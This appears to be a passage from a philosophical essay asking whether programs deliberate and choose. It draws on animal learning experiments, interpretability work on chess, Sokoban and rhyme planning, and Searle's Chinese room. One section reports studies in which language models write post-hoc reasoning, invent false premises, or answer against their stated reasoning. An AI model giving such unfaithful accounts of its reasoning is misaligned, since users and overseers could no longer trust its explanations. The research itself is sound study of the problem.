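Perhaps a chooser has to believe that it can do otherwise, even if it doesn't need to be able to. Van Inwagen thought that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing both that they can do it and that they can refrain. In his example, you are in a room with two doors. You believe that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but you have no idea which is which. It is hard to imagine deliberating about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen concluded that people who deny free will contradict themselves whenever they deliberate.

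Derk Pereboom denies that people have the free will that moral responsibility requires, but he thinks that he can deliberate without contradicting himself. On his account, a person who deliberates rationally must be uncertain about what they will do. They must also believe that their deliberation will be effective, so that if they judge one action to be best, they will normally do it as a result. Neither condition requires them to believe that the future is open.

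This also explains van Inwagen's example of the doors. You are uncertain which door you will leave by, but you don't believe that deciding on the left-hand door would get you through it, because it may be the locked one. Pereboom's account seems better than van Inwagen's, because a convinced determinist can sit in a restaurant and wonder what to order. The determinist believes that only one order will happen but doesn't know which, and expects to get whatever they decide on.

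A chess program has something that corresponds to both conditions. It has no record of its move until it finishes its search, and it then outputs the move that the search rated best. It doesn't need to represent whether determinism is true.

### Why randomness does not help

Some try to make room for free choice by adding chance, so that the outcome isn't fixed. The standard objection is that a person doesn't control an act that happens by chance, so the act can't be free, as *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) explains. Van Inwagen named this the *Mind* argument, after the journal in which it often appeared. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives the example of people who toss a coin because they can't decide, so that the toss determines the outcome instead of a decision of their own.

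Language models are a good test, because their developers add randomness on purpose. A model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) a score, and the scores become probabilities by the formula

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

where z<sub>i</sub> is the score of word i and T is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the highest score dominates. At zero, where the formula would divide by zero, the program simply takes the word with the highest score. Suppose that there are only three possible words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

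| Temperature | "soup" (2) | "fish" (1) | "rice" (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

To pick a word, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.72 falls between 0.665 and 0.91, so the output is "fish". The same draw at a temperature of 0.5 gives "soup". The scores and everything else the model computed about the sentence are the same in both cases.

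The draw normally comes from a seed, so the process can still be deterministic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set a seed for each request and get the same output again, even at a temperature above zero. It would be strange if a user could take away a model's ability to choose by setting a seed.

At a temperature of zero, a language model makes no random draw, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often does not. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

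These differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two words have almost equal scores, a difference this small can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

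But rounding doesn't explain why the order changes from one run to the next. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the company's explanation. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server, which nobody controls. When the company used code that gives the same result whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS reports that its version of such code slows the software by about 34% on average.

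So other users' requests sometimes make a chatbot's answers vary, even without the built-in randomness that Rehak supposed was the cause. The model had no more control over what it said when it gave 80 different answers than when it gave one, and nobody would say that the engineers who fixed the arithmetic had stopped it from choosing.

A program can still have a reason to use chance. In poker, a player who never bluffs is easy to beat, so a program might compare several strategies and find that bluffing one time in five wins the most. If a random number then makes it bluff in a particular hand, the number explains why it bluffed in that hand, while the comparison explains why it bluffs one time in five.

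### Why unpredictability is not freedom

Lloyd instead looks for the source of our feeling of freedom in the limits of prediction. He proves that no general method can predict every decider's answer faster than the decider itself can reach it. By a decider he means anything that takes in a question, processes it and answers yes or no. Failing to answer within the time limit counts as no.

His proof supposes that there is a fast enough predictor and derives a contradiction. Give every decider a number, and give the questions numbers too. Now build a contrary decider that works like this:

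1. It receives question number k.
2. It uses the predictor to find out how decider k answers question k.
3. It gives the opposite answer.

The contrary decider is itself a decider, so it has a number, say 500. On question 500, it gives the opposite of the answer predicted for decider 500, so the predictor is wrong. A predictor that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the time limit.

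The same holds for a decider that tries to predict itself. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, which its author published without fully endorsing, gives a shorter version of the argument. If a program could call a subroutine that predicted its next action, a programmer could make the program do something else. The post suggests that "could" is simply how not knowing what one will do feels from the inside.

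These results are about general methods, and many particular deciders are still easy to predict. A commenter on the post points out that one can often prove what a specific algorithm will do. People can be predictable too. Lloyd's wife always knew what he would order at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos.

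Lloyd uses his result to propose a test that deciders give themselves. A decider that reasons, can model its own behaviour, and can't predict its own decisions is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model anything, while a phone's operating system might pass. Lloyd says the test is only for believing that one is free, so an incompatibilist can accept the whole proof and say that it explains an illusion of freedom.

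Unpredictability is also neither necessary nor sufficient for choice. A program that scrambles passwords is designed so that nobody can tell what it will output without running it, but it doesn't weigh options. A chess program that compares every move and always takes a free queen is easy to predict. List makes a similar point about people, who are often predictable because they have good reasons for what they choose.

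Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, use a story about a cook to show that whether someone is free can't depend on how fast a computer predicts what they do. John knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists had scanned him and his apartment and locked a computer in a safe to simulate what he would do. If the computer finishes before breakfast, they can show him that they knew what he would make. If it finishes afterwards, they can open the safe and show him that his state the night before was enough to produce the omelette.

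Krumm and Müller think it matters more how the computer got its answer. If it had to reproduce John's memory of his wife to predict the omelette, the memory was a real source of his decision, and the computer has only repeated that decision. If it could use some unrelated shortcut, John might have reason to worry. Krumm and Müller conjecture that most computations have no such shortcut, but they have not proved this and found it difficult even to state precisely. It can't be true of every computation, since a table of chess endgames gives the result of a long search without repeating any of the search.

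## Experiments that separate deliberation from stored response

A table of stored moves and a program that compares moves can behave the same way in every situation, so behaviour alone cannot prove which one we are watching. But no rat or person has a complete table. Their stored responses come from evolution and experience, so an experimenter who controls the experience can create a situation that those responses don't cover. In Drescher's example, someone builds a bridge over the cliff, and the agent that predicts outcomes can cross it without a new rule. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on rats for decades. With a neural network, researchers can also change an internal state directly and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were comparing moves.

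### Spoiling the food

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Perhaps the pellets have simply strengthened a link between being in the box and pressing, in which case the rat has a stored response that contains no record of pellets. Or perhaps the rat has learned that pressing produces pellets, and presses because it wants them. It will press either way. To find out which is true, an experimenter can change the value of the pellets separately from the pressing:

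1. Train the rat to press the lever for pellets.
2. Give it pellets on their own, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Repeat this until the rat eats far fewer of them.
3. Let the rat press the lever again, but deliver no pellets, and count the presses.

The third step has to take place without pellets. If pressing still produced them, the rat could learn from their taste that pressing now leads to something nasty, which would weaken even a stored response. Without pellets, the rat never gets a bad one from pressing the lever. If it presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

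Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one earned by pressing a lever and one that came whatever they did. They then used illness to make one group averse to the earned food and the other averse to the free food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less. Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so the illness itself can't explain the difference.

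With enough practice, the effect can disappear. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that went on pressing for pellets they would have refused to eat. About 360 rewarded presses can produce such a habit if the rat is free to press for long periods. But when rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, their pressing still depended on the pellets' value after about 1,054 rewards. Bouton's laboratory found that predictability made the difference. Rats formed a habit if they earned food during every tone, but not if they earned it during only half of them. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can predict the reward. Pressing the same lever for the same food can therefore be either habitual or goal-directed, and the two kinds of press look the same.

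The test is complicated because a rat may need to taste the food again to find out that it dislikes it. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They injected some rats with lithium chloride immediately after the rats drank the sugar water, and others six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test.

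Balleine and his colleagues think that different processes control the two actions. The first depends on a value that the rat has learned by tasting. The second is so close to the food that the rat's learned attraction or aversion to the food affects it directly. On this view, an animal may perform an action less after its reward has been spoiled, even though it has not considered the value of the outcome.

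An animal can also care about an outcome without comparing it with others. A rat with one lever could press less because the pellets have lost their appeal, without weighing pressing against anything else. Robert Rescorla, in an experiment described by Balleine and colleagues, gave rats something closer to a choice. They could press a lever or pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. After he paired one of these rewards with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it. They must have known which action led to which reward. But each action might have varied with the value of its own reward, without the rats ever comparing the two rewards.

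### Learning from an unusual trial

Psychologists can change the value of an action for people without making them ill. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people complete 201 trials of a two-step game. In the first step, a player picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money, and these chances drift slowly during the game.

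Suppose that on one trial a player picks A, lands on the blue screen, which is unusual, and wins money there. A player who repeats whatever paid will pick A again. But a player who uses the 70% rule should switch to B, because B is the better way to get back to blue. Say the player valued both screens at 0.50 before the win and now values blue at 0.60. Then the two symbols are worth

A: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53

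B: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57

The win has raised the value of B more than that of A, even though the player didn't pick B. The two strategies favour different symbols whenever the first step has an unusual result:

| Screen after picking A | Result | Favoured next by repeating what paid | Favoured next by using the 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (usual) | Money | A | A |
| Red (usual) | Nothing | B | B |
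| Blue (unusual) | Money | A | B |
| Blue (unusual) | Nothing | B | A |

Researchers call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, because the second uses a model of what leads to what. The players used both. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to money, but this effect depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both strategies' predictions, although the researchers had expected it to follow only the model-free ones.

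This rules out the simplest kind of stored response, but not every kind. A player could follow the rule "stay after a win on the usual screen or a loss on the unusual one, and otherwise switch". That rule matches the last column exactly and requires no prediction about either symbol. Someone might work it out during 201 trials and then apply it automatically. So the case for comparison is strongest in the early trials, or after the experimenter changes something that such a rule doesn't cover.

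Someone who fails to plan in this game may still be able to plan. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, an earlier study had found that the original version gave players little incentive to use the model-based strategy. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no evidence of model-based planning in the two-step game, in patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe or in the comparison group. But in a harder game, the board game Four-in-a-Row, the same patients searched less far ahead than the comparison group. More recently, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* again found a mixture of the two strategies in the two-step game.

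Researchers have also adapted the game for rats. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* describes an experiment in which using a drug to silence either the orbitofrontal cortex or the upper part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, made the rats' choices less model-based. This shows that both regions contribute to model-based choice, which a brain scan could not show.

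### Rats at a junction

At a fork in a maze, a rat will often stop and turn its head one way and then the other, as if thinking about where to go. Its hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells while the rat runs around, researchers can learn which cells correspond to which spots, and can then work out from the firing alone which location the cells represent.

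Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, found that as rats made a decision at a junction, the location decoded from their neural activity swept ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity that alternated between two upcoming paths at 8 cycles per second.

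This looks like deliberation, especially since the signs of it fade with practice. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) write in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* that the forward sweeps appear early in learning and soon disappear, as the rat's choice becomes a habit. Hasz and Redish (2018) report in the corrected abstract of *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* that rats looked back and forth less at the first choice point as they repeated the same choice, and more at the second after something unexpected had happened.

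But the sweeps may be a general way of scanning space. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) describes sweeps that alternate between left and right, and suggests the brain may need a way to sample its surroundings that doesn't depend on experience. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) reports this alternation in recordings from a rat in an M-shaped maze. It appeared at the junction, but also on the way back, when the rat always had to make the same turn, and even at corners with only one way to go. Cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with much of its input, fired in the same pattern about 35 milliseconds earlier.

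A rat at a corner with one exit has nothing to choose between, so alternating sweeps alone can't be a sign of choosing. The recordings came from a single animal, though, and the brain could still use a general scanning rhythm to consider options when there are several. Nakano and colleagues propose testing this with an F-shaped maze, with both arms on the same side. If the sweeps alternate between the arms there, a fixed left-right rhythm can't explain them.

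*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,651 sweeps in five rats that had to reach a remembered goal by stepping from platform to platform. The sweeps tended to point towards the goal, whichever way the rat was facing or moving, and did so more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes. This is good evidence that sweeps are related to the task. But the relevant sweeps happened while the rat was waiting, before it knew which two platforms it could choose between, so they can't have been a comparison of those platforms. A sweep's direction also didn't predict which way the rat would move.

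These findings all come from decoding, so they show that the hippocampus carries information about places ahead, but not that this information makes the rat turn left or right. Experiments that damage or silence the hippocampus give mixed results. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that hippocampal damage made rats choose less accurately when they had to remember where a reward was. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, however, silencing the hippocampus had little effect on how well rats found new routes to a fixed home, though it ruined their performance when they had to remember a location that kept changing.

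Even a clear result would have shown only that the rat needs its hippocampus. To show that a represented path affects the choice, an experimenter would have to change the representation of one path, leave everything else alone, and see where the rat goes. This is very hard in a brain but fairly easy in a neural network, where researchers can read and overwrite every number.

### Chess without explicit search

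A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Training sets the strengths of the connections between layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that networks learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't understand how they do most of what they do. So a sceptic who says that a network only matches patterns is making a claim about its internal workings, which could be true or false.

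A chess-playing network seemed to support the sceptic. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained networks to approximate the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish 16 without using its search. The largest played at grandmaster level against people on the Lichess server, though it remained weaker than Stockfish. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), it had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and reached a rating of 2895 at blitz, a fast form of chess. More recent networks have reached a similar standard without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project, which made a single pass through its 15 layers for each move and won all five games against a human player rated over 2100.

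A program can compare its options without searching. The 2024 network reached its rating by learning a value function, which estimates how good a move or position is. A program using such a function gets an estimate for every legal move and picks the highest, much as it would if it looked up the result of each move in an endgame table. BT4 is a harder case because it ranks moves directly from the board, without a separate estimate of where each one leads, so any evaluation of consequences must happen within its layers.

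*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested for look-ahead in an earlier Leela network. The main method was to replace the network's internal values for one square with those from a run on a different position, then measure how much its preference for its original move changed.

In difficult puzzles with one correct line of play, changing the network's values for the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the move it preferred now. If the network reacted only to the present position, there would be no reason for those squares to matter especially. So the network represents later moves, and these representations help determine its output.

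The study looked at only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compared several. It also selected puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the network may rely on simpler methods elsewhere. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that how the network looks ahead varies a lot between positions, and that it considers more than one sequence of moves, which is closer to deliberation than anything in the earlier study.

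A network can also work out a good line and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles in which a Leela network seems to find the right move partway through its calculation and then drop it. The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, but preferences it had acquired in training overrode the look-ahead.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence of planning in a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned by trial and error to solve four-box puzzles on an eight-by-eight grid. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure.

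Bush and his colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would step onto it and from which direction. These probes did much better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed information about its future moves that a simple formula couldn't get from the board alone.

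When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, the network replaced a short path that wouldn't work with a longer one. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start, its plans kept improving.

They then changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. A probe has a list of numbers, *w*, for each of its possible answers. Adding this list to the network's values for a square, *g*, pushes the network towards representing that answer:

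g′ = g + w

The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction that led along it. They counted a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with lists of random numbers of a similar size. They used 200 puzzles in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box did, and made the changes in each of the network's three layers separately:

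| Layer changed | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes had very uneven effects, but the probes' changes worked much more often in every layer. The researchers decoded a represented route and altered it, and the network went a different way. The recordings of rats included no such intervention. Altering the network's route is much like changing a route in the delivery robot's memory, so the network comes close to passing the same test for having options represented inside it.

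I am less sure that the network compares routes. The researchers ruled out the short route, but they also wrote in the first step of the long one, which is partly an instruction to take it. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans comes mostly from individual examples in which it replaced a bad path with a better one, and they didn't find a score for each route that they could raise or lower. Still, a network that drops an unworkable path before taking a step is doing more than repeating a learned response to the board.

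### Selecting a rhyme before writing the line

Because a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, it is natural to think that it never considers where a sentence is going. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found otherwise when they looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it a first line that ended with "grab it" and let it write a second line to rhyme. At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, features for possible rhyming words were already active. (A feature is a pattern in the model's internal values that goes with a particular word or idea.)

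The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So the features helped to produce the ending rather than merely predicting it, and when one candidate became unavailable, the model used another and wrote a line that led to it.

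Later work shows why it matters to change the features as well as read them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took two first lines with different rhymes, copied the internal state at the line break from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the line the state came from.

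In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model it had almost no effect, even where the probe had done well. Those models used the last word of the first line to find the rhyme, and replacing the state at that word changed the rhyme. The information at their line breaks may have been only a by-product. A researcher who used only probes would have concluded that all of these models planned the rhyme at the line break, when only Gemma-3-27B did. The 63% is a rough figure because it comes from five pairs of lines with 20 attempts each, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

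Planning a rhyme also takes more than selecting it early. A writer who has "rabbit" in mind must choose the earlier words so that "rabbit" fits at the end. *What's the plan?* (2026), which tested 23 models, calls the early representation of the target forward planning and the choice of words that lead to it backward planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found forward planning but not backward planning in Qwen-3 models. When the researchers weakened the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another, the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme. The words before it also changed, but not in a way that reliably made the new rhyme fit better.

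Several candidate rhymes are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and suppressing one leads the model to use another, so it does more than react to the previous word. But none of this work establishes that a model compares rhymes by how good a line each would allow. One rhyme might be the strongest candidate simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

### Whether written reasoning determines the answer

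Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The text often goes through several options and their consequences, so it reads like a record of deliberation. It could be one, or the model might already have settled on an answer and then written reasons for it. There are two simple possibilities:

```
Through the text:    early state ──> reasoning ──> answer

Around the text:     early state ──> reasoning
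                     early state ──> answer
```

Changing the reasoning should change the answer if the upper diagram is right, and make no difference if the lower one is. Both kinds of influence may also exist in the same model. Reading the answer from an early state doesn't show which diagram is right, because that state could fix the answer in either way.

Several studies from 2026 found that a model's answer can be present very early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's decision whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program that it can use during a task. A simple probe could predict the decision with very high confidence from the model's internal state before it answered, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the internal state towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of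 examples, depending on the model and the set of tasks. When the decision changed, the model often justified the new one in its written reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways a model's reasoning can accommodate an answer that researchers have pushed it towards. The model may invent a false premise that supports the answer, or give true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. In this study, pushing a model along the direction the probe had found changed its answers far more than pushing it equally far in an unrelated direction.

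The comparison with a random push matters because any large enough disturbance might change a model's answer. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) includes this comparison in a test where a Qwen model had two documents and answered from one of them. Over 200 trials, the model used the second document 51.5% of the time. Pushing its internal state one way raised this to 74.7% of the trials in which it used either document, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 32.2%. A random push of the same size left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma model, where the push changed the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random push.

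Sometimes a model's written reasoning doesn't support its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives an example in which the reasoning points to option B and the model answers D. The paper also reports that in the small model Gemma-2-2B, reasoning that scored well for its concepts had hardly more causal effect on the answer than other reasoning. On a set of school science questions, reasoning with an above-average concept score had an above-average effect 52% of the time, compared with 48% for the rest. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence of what produced the answer.

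But written reasoning can also drive what a model does. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied models that write their reasoning before they decide how to move through a space. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed text, the decisions became much worse. The models might only have been copying words such as "turn right" from their reasoning, so the researchers also tried plausible reasoning that led to the wrong direction. The decisions worsened to a similar degree, which the researchers take as evidence that the models follow the conclusion of the reasoning.

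These results are compatible. The navigation study shows that text can cause a decision, and the tool study shows that an earlier state can influence both the decision and the text. Changing the earlier state while holding the written reasoning fixed could test whether that state also influences the decision directly. The wide range in the tool study, from 7% to 79%, suggests that the result will depend on the model and the task. Written reasoning adds little when the model can answer a short question at once, but a long calculation may need the intermediate results that the model writes down.

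A model that settles on an answer before it writes may still have deliberated. It might have compared the options internally, as the Sokoban network seems to compare routes, and then written an unreliable account of the comparison. Or it might have reacted to a familiar pattern in the question. Experiments on the timing of conscious decisions raise a similar question about people. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart from the experiments with early answers, because they intervened directly on the decision, and either kind of system would change its answer in response. A better test would follow Adams and Dickinson, who left the lever alone and changed the value of the food. Researchers would change what the model represents about the result of calling a tool, for example by making it represent the tool as broken, and see whether it stops calling the tool without any direct intervention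 on the decision.

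## Whether a program's scores mean anything to it

Even if an experiment proved that a program compares its options, a sceptic could still deny that it evaluates them. The program has a 3 in one memory cell, a 1 in another and a circuit that finds the larger. People decided that 3 means "better than 1". If they had decided that the numbers stood for eggs in a basket, the circuit would have worked the same way.

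*Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum* includes an example in which someone enters an enormous differential equation into a computer and the number 17 appears on the screen. The computer scientist Klaus Haefner, Weizenbaum's opponent in the interview, said that the 17 is exciting news for the user. Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, replied that it is information only if somebody interprets it with reference to the problem. Haefner's point hardly answers someone who doubts that a program's scores mean anything to it, because the 17 isn't news to the computer.

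The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the terms "derived" and "original" meaning for the difference, and he explains them in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis. Something has derived meaning if it gets that meaning from something else that already has meaning. A red traffic light, for example, means "stop" because people agreed that it would. Original meaning does not come from elsewhere in this way. The sceptic claims that a program's scores have only derived meaning.

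Whether higher or lower scores count as better is partly a matter of convention. A programmer could put a minus sign in front of every score and make the program take the lowest instead of the highest, and it would play the same moves. But under either convention the program plays the moves with scores at one end of the scale, and in that limited sense those scores are better for the program, whatever anybody calls them. A sceptic can reply that a sieve keeps large stones and lets small ones through, and nobody thinks it prefers large stones.

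### A clerk who does not know it is chess

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that running a program cannot give symbols any meaning for the thing that runs it. Searle presented it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he leaves angrily without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer "no", as a person would.

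Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People hand in a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, these people call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he follows the program so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.

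The same can be done with chess. Suppose a clerk gets a card with nine rows in three groups, headed A, B and C. Each row has two numbers, and the clerk follows these rules:

1. In each row, add the first number to a tenth of the second.
2. In each group, copy out the lowest result.
3. Find the highest of the three copied numbers, and write the letter of its group on a slip of paper.

Using the figures from the earlier example, the clerk copies out 0.4, 0.3 and −1.2 and writes "A". Someone outside then moves a piece. The clerk has done the whole comparison but may think it is about freight charges. A much thicker rule book, written in a code that never mentioned chess, would let the clerk generate the positions and count the pawns too. The clerk does understand numbers, but we could replace the numerals with unfamiliar marks and supply a table for adding them.

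Searle acknowledges that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open. He thinks we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our own purposes, and that it proves nothing about doors. He thinks a computer has no understanding at all, not even a partial one like his grasp of German.

### The systems reply

The most common answer to Searle is that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and the system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Haugeland takes this view. He agrees that Searle, acting as the processor, wouldn't understand Chinese, but he calls this beside the point because nobody ever suggested that the processor would. Similarly, nobody thinks that the part of a chess computer that adds numbers knows what a bishop is.

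Searle replies that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so nothing would be left that could understand it. A clerk with an extraordinary memory could likewise beat a chess club by telephone without knowing that it was a game.

This doesn't follow, because a part of someone may be able to do something that the person can't. A woman's immune system distinguishes a virus from her own cells even if she has never heard of viruses. The clerk can't tell us whether a knight is worth more than a pawn, but if we change the rule about tenths, the moves will change. So a comparison of chess positions is going on in the clerk's head, though the clerk doesn't know what is being compared.

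Searle anticipated this, and says that even if there are two subsystems in him, they are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only grounds for saying that the Chinese one understands are that it runs a program and gives the right answers, and whether these are enough is the point in dispute. By that standard, he argues, his stomach would understand things too, because someone could describe digestion as information processing.

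The stomach is a weaker example of choosing, since it has no states that represent two actions and help determine which one it takes. But on the main point, Searle seems right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think the scores mean anything to the system. The reply shows only that the clerk's ignorance is a poor reason to deny that they do.

### The robot reply

Perhaps the symbols in the Chinese room mean nothing because they are cut off from the world. Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, this suggestion follows causal theories of reference, in which a word refers to something because of a causal connection with it.

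Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot. Some of the symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would go on matching shapes. Again, Searle's failure to understand doesn't show that the robot fails to. He also points out, correctly, that anyone who makes this reply admits that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. They then have to say which connections with the world matter.

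A program needs less connection to the outside world to deal with chess than with hamburgers. On a chess server, a knight is an entry in a record, together with rules about how the entry may change. The record is the game, so a program that changes the record is connected to the knight without needing a camera. But the record doesn't make it good for the program to have a knight or bad to lose one.

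Searle accepts that things other than people could understand. He says that we are machines ourselves, and that Martians made of different stuff might have minds. He claims that brains produce meaning through their physical causal powers, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry, and that a program alone cannot supply those powers. But he doesn't say which powers they are, so an engineer couldn't test whether a particular machine had them.

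### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum was more interested in what people bring to a choice than in what symbols mean. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to SSRC's short summary of the book, deciding is a computation that someone can ultimately program, while choosing comes from judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In these terms, the chess program decides on move A but doesn't choose it.

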